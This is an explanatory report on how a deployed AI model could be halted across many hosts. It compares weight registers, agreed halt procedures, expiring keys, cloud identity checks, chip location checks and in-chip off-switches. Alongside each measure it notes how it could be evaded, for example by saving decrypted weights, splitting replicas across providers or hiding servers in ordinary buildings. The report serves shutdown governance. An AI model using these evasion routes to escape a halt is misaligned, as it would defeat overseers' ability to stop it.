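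The decision to halt Fable 5 in June 2026 took about a day, but the model had been on sale for only three days and its users could return to an older one. Providers often give two to six months' notice before a planned retirement, which suggests how much time customers would want if a model had been part of their work for a year. An official who halted such a model overnight would certainly disrupt that work, to prevent a harm that might never happen.

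Customers' dependence on the model would also affect the hosts. If appeals from hospitals and banks lowered each host's chance of stopping in time from 95% to 80%, the chance that all five hosts stopped in time would fall from 77% to 33%.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical access to switch a system off, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Suppose an insurer lets a model handle its claims and, over three years, the staff who used to do the work leave. The insurer could still switch the model off, but it would have nobody left to process the claims by hand.

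## What would make a halt across many hosts faster and more certain?

Most hosts keep running a model until somebody persuades or orders them to stop. Some proposals would make it easier to get hosts to stop, by keeping a record of where the copies are and having each host agree in advance on what it will do. Others would make a copy stop unless somebody renews its permission to run.

| Proposal | What it does | Hosts it reaches | How ready it is | How it could fail |
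|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of weights | Lists everyone who holds a copy | Known holders of closed models | Needs no new technology | Misses secret copies, and would help a thief |
| Agreed procedures and rehearsals | Settle who can order a halt and what each host does | Developers and the clouds they work with | Need no new technology | A host refuses, or an attacker fakes an order |
| Keys that expire | Make the weights unusable without regular renewal | Hosts with suitable secure hardware | Google has something similar; wider use may take years | A host saves an unencrypted copy |
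| Identity checks and records | Show who is renting chips | Clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces | Partly in use | Customers split their work or hide behind other companies |
| Chip location tracking | Shows roughly where a chip is | Owners of recent data center chips | Feasible soon in software | Reveals the place but not the model |
| Off-switches in chips | Stop a chip when its license runs out | Owners of new chips | Years away | Old chips keep working, and the key holder may abuse its power |

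### A list of every copy

A register of weights would list each organisation that holds a model's file, the sites where it stores the file, any compressed or fine-tuned versions, and a contact who can be reached at night. If thirty-nine of forty registered holders confirm that they have stopped, the developer knows which one to chase. Without the register, the developer might wrongly conclude from those thirty-nine confirmations that the halt is complete.

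A register of authorised copies seems feasible for a closed model, because every such copy came from the developer or from a host the developer chose. The register should list stored files rather than running replicas, since software adds and removes replicas all day. It would not include copies held by thieves or by people who downloaded an open-weight model. A thief could also use the register to find the site with the weakest security, so the developer might keep the full list and give officials only the holders' names and contacts.

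A register of chips could cover some of the gaps. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose giving every high-performance AI chip an identifier at the factory and recording its owners, movements and declared use in a central database. Customs officers could then seize undeclared chips. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that a register is more practical for these chips than for most goods, because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. Investigators would still have to find out which models the registered chips were running.

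### Agreeing the procedure in advance

Anthropic lost time in June 2026 working out what the government's letter required, and OpenAI lost time in September because staff were unsure whether to stop a training run. Developers and clouds could save some of this time by agreeing who can order a halt, how a host checks that the order is genuine, and how soon the halt must finish. They would also need to decide what happens to fine-tuned versions and to agents in the middle of a job.

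A developer could rehearse an emergency halt with little disruption during a planned retirement, since few customers still depend on a model on its last day. It could send the emergency instruction instead of the routine one and time how long each host takes to refuse requests in every region. The drill would test the shutdown process and the contacts, but not whether a host would obey if the model were still earning it a lot of money.

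Ansari includes an "inference-time off-switch and kill-chain" among twenty mechanisms for governing models in use. It covers slowing down an account, suspending it, retiring a version of a model after notice, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. Ansari rates it "currently deployable", which means only that a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology.

The evidence for that rating comes mostly from routine procedures, namely Anthropic's rules for throttling, suspending and finally cutting off customers who break its usage policy, and the normal processes AWS, OpenAI and Google use to retire models. Google also has a procedure for revoking access to certain advanced models, including Claude Fable and Mythos, which is closer to an emergency halt. But slowly retiring a model or quickly suspending one customer is poor preparation for cutting off every customer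 from a model at once.

### How much do today's tools cover?

Fifteen of Ansari's mechanisms already have a commercial basis, including logging who made each request, limiting how many requests an account can send, and restricting the regions where a model runs. Two more need engineering work, two need research, and one is speculative. The less mature ones include most of the cryptographic methods that would let an outsider verify what a host is running.

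Ansari also assesses each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the company deploying the model, the user, and anyone who retrains it. The off-switch is adequate against two of the twelve, partly effective against five, inadequate against two, and not applicable to the other three.

Seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself, because such a state can run its own servers and ignore the platforms that operate the controls. The other three offer partial protection. One is rate limiting, on the grounds that the state would still need commercial platforms to reach commercial scale. Rate limiting would offer little protection if the state only wanted to run a few hundred agents.

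Ansari also rates the off-switch as inadequate against the most capable people who retrain models. This may be too pessimistic for a hosted model, because the cloud's controls for refusing requests are outside the model, where retraining doesn't affect them. Ansari accepts that such controls can survive retraining, but chose not to count them in the ratings.

All these ratings are one author's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Nobody independently checked the adversary ratings, so the finding about states rests on Ansari's judgement alone. The finding is still persuasive, because a commercial platform can't enforce its rules on servers it doesn't operate.

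Ansari finds that cloud platforms have the most power to enforce rules on AI in use. Ten of the twenty mechanisms are main tools for cloud platforms, compared with seven for a national regulator and one for a voluntary industry agreement. Rehearsals of a halt would therefore be most useful if they included cloud platforms, and more reliable if contracts or laws required the platforms to take part.

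### Weights that need a fresh key

Hosts might store the weights encrypted and need a new key from the developer every day to keep using them. To halt the model, the developer would stop sending keys. As long as no host could get around the encryption, a halt across twenty hosts would then depend on one decision by the developer instead of a separate decision by each host.

Google's connected Gemini server already works much like this, shutting down after 30 minutes without contact. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a related idea called model locking. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and only approved chips could decrypt and run them. A regulator or a group of safety evaluators would control the keys. The proposal is meant to control a model's first release, but it could also be used to withdraw the model later if the approval expired. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate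 that model locking needs one to five years of research.

The developer has to choose how long each key lasts. With daily keys that hosts renew at different times, the average host would stop after 12 hours and the last after 24. Keys that expire sooner would stop a dangerous model faster, but a brief network failure would then cause an outage for every customer.

A halt would take longer at installations without an internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that hardware can check a license offline and somebody can deliver the next one by hand. A ministry that received a new license every 30 days could run a withdrawn model for up to a month. That is slow, but it sets a deadline, which Google's air-gapped systems don't appear to have.

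Expiring keys would fail if a host saved the decrypted weights, because it would no longer need a key. Secure hardware is supposed to prevent this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists repeated successful attacks on Intel's version, SGX. Expiring keys also wouldn't help with open-weight models, whose weights are public and unencrypted.

### Who is renting the chips?

Identity checks could help with the hosts that a developer never chose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Heim and colleagues rate record-keeping by cloud companies as "highly feasible" because the companies already record each customer's chips and hours for billing. Egan and Heim propose adding up each customer's chip-hours and issuing warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold. The cloud company would not need to read the customer's data or code.

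A threshold designed to catch training would miss almost all inference. Compare a three-month run on 100,000 GPUs with one eight-GPU replica running for a month:

100,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million GPU-hours

8 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days = 5,760 GPU-hours

The training run uses 37,500 times as much. A threshold low enough to catch the replica would also catch a great many ordinary businesses.

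Cloud companies could try to recognise what customers are doing from power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to disguise their work. Recognising training is also much easier than recognising which model a customer is serving.

During a halt, investigators would mainly use the records to find out whom to call. A customer that one company turned away could still go to another, or spread its replicas over several. Ansari compares this with money laundering, where banks in more than 200 jurisdictions check customers under shared international standards. That system took thirty years to build, and Ansari argues that it handles evasion only because countries coordinate. Penalties also help. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a $1.3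 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks.

### Where are the chips?

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded question from a trusted server nearby. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt gets the answer 10 milliseconds after asking, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way:

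5 milliseconds × 300 km = 1,500 km

The chip must therefore be within 1,500 km of Frankfurt, and can't be in China. Its owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but making it seem closer would be very hard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. NVIDIA's H100 already has secure hardware that might support this kind of location check.

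Chip location checks would be much more useful for a halt if governments also required owners to keep powerful chips in declared data centers. Officials would then have a finite list of buildings to inspect, and a chip that responded from anywhere else, or stopped responding, would be suspicious. Inspections need no new technology, but they take a lot of staff and leave buildings unmonitored between visits.

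Undeclared buildings would be harder to find. Electricity use and infrared images can reveal large ones, but a few replicas of a model need little power. Training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. At two kilowatts per GPU, an eight-GPU server needs 16 kilowatts, about a ninth as much, and could run in an ordinary office building without attracting attention.

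### An off-switch inside the chip

The most ambitious proposal would let an authority stop a chip without knowing where it is. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would build thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every AI accelerator. An "off" signal might never reach a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, so each block stops by default and works only if it has recently received permission:

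1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it does nothing.
2. The block generates a long random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner sends it to the authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of countries.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
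5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops again until it receives a new license.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. The public key can check a signature but can't create one, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it from the chip.

Each block also does a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right. If a block stops, the chip's results are wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5%.

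The design has two weaknesses as a way to halt a particular model. It is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips together, but one copy of a large model may need only eight. Petrie argues that defeating even one chip would take thousands of precise alterations, but a rich attacker might still be willing to do that for eight. The switch also stops everything running on the chip. Licenses that allow only specific weights could target one model, but Petrie leaves them for future work.

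The bigger problem is delay. Petrie writes that hardware takes "years to design and manufacture", and that new accelerators take even longer to replace old ones, but gives no figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If chip makers started in January 2027, the chips would be sufficiently widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Today's chips would still have no switch, and people could still use them to run today's open-weight models.

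A weaker version could arrive much sooner. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Petrie's estimate that companies could add licensing to existing chips within a year by updating the firmware, the basic software that controls the chips. Skilled attackers might be able to undo the update. In a version RAND describes, a chip without a valid license would slow to 1% of its normal performance, so ten thousand replicas would do the work of about a hundred.

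### What carries over from the Pause Button?

Al Ramiah and colleagues designed their "Compute Pause Button" plan to stop training runs above a certain size. Two of its main controls would have almost no effect on a model that has already been trained.

The first is a cap on the total number of calculations, for which regulators often suggest 10²⁵. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two calculations per active parameter to produce a token. Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, so it could produce about 96 trillion tokens before reaching the cap:

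10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 52 billion) ≈ 96 trillion

At 10,000 tokens a second, one replica would take about 300 years. The second control limits connections between groups of chips to stop anyone from assembling a large training cluster, but a replica that fits in one server doesn't need those connections.

Limits on chip production and exports would affect serving only gradually, by making it harder to add new machines. Identity checks, chip records, model locking and expiring licenses carry over best to serving, because they control who can use a chip or a model, however small the job. Al Ramiah and colleagues present expiring licenses as a way to ration training, but a chip without a license couldn't run a deployed model either.

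### What if somebody misuses the switch?

A government that could stop any AI chip in the world would have enormous power over other countries. In June 2026, the US government needed Anthropic's cooperation to withdraw Fable 5 from European hospitals. If it had held the keys to the hospitals' chips, it could have stopped every model they used, including European ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects many states to find such power unacceptable and considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones.

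Petrie and others reply that several independent parties could share control, so that a chip would need signatures from more than one of them. How well this works depends on the number of signatures. Suppose five governments each hold a key:

| Signatures needed to keep a chip running | Governments that must refuse to stop it | Keys a thief must steal to run it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
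| 1 | 5 | 1 |

If all five governments have to sign for chips to keep running, stolen keys are of little use, but any one government can switch off everybody's chips. If one signature is enough, no government can shut the chips off alone, but a single friendly government or a single stolen key can keep a dangerous model running. Requiring three of the five signatures is a reasonable compromise, though three governments would have to agree in an emergency. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

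An attacker might also try to switch the chips off. Destroying every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, and blocking the network would stop them once their licenses ran out. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups of the keys in different places, issuing licenses that last for days, and having satellite links or couriers ready. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not affect them all. These precautions are sensible, but licenses that last for days would also let a dangerous model run for days.

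They do not address the risk of putting chips in fewer buildings. A fire, power cut or missile strike at one large site would disable more of a country's AI services than the same event at one of fifty small sites. Governments could reduce this risk by declaring many sites instead of a few, but this would require more inspections.

Privacy is a different kind of objection, because the system could cause harm even when it works as intended. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of people's communications, and says it is unclear whether existing privacy laws allow as much monitoring as enforcement would need. Google already does some of this monitoring, keeping the prompts and answers of certain advanced models, including Claude Fable, for 60 days. Even Petrie's off-switch requires a chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which could worry the operator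 of an air-gapped system who wants no data to leave the building.

Supporters of identity checks reply that cloud companies can count chip-hours without looking at customers' work. This reply is convincing for halting a model on a known host, which only has to recognise the model's name and refuse the request, but less so for finding a hidden copy on a rented server. Heim and colleagues judged that detailed checks of what a customer is running were "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though they thought secure hardware might eventually change that.
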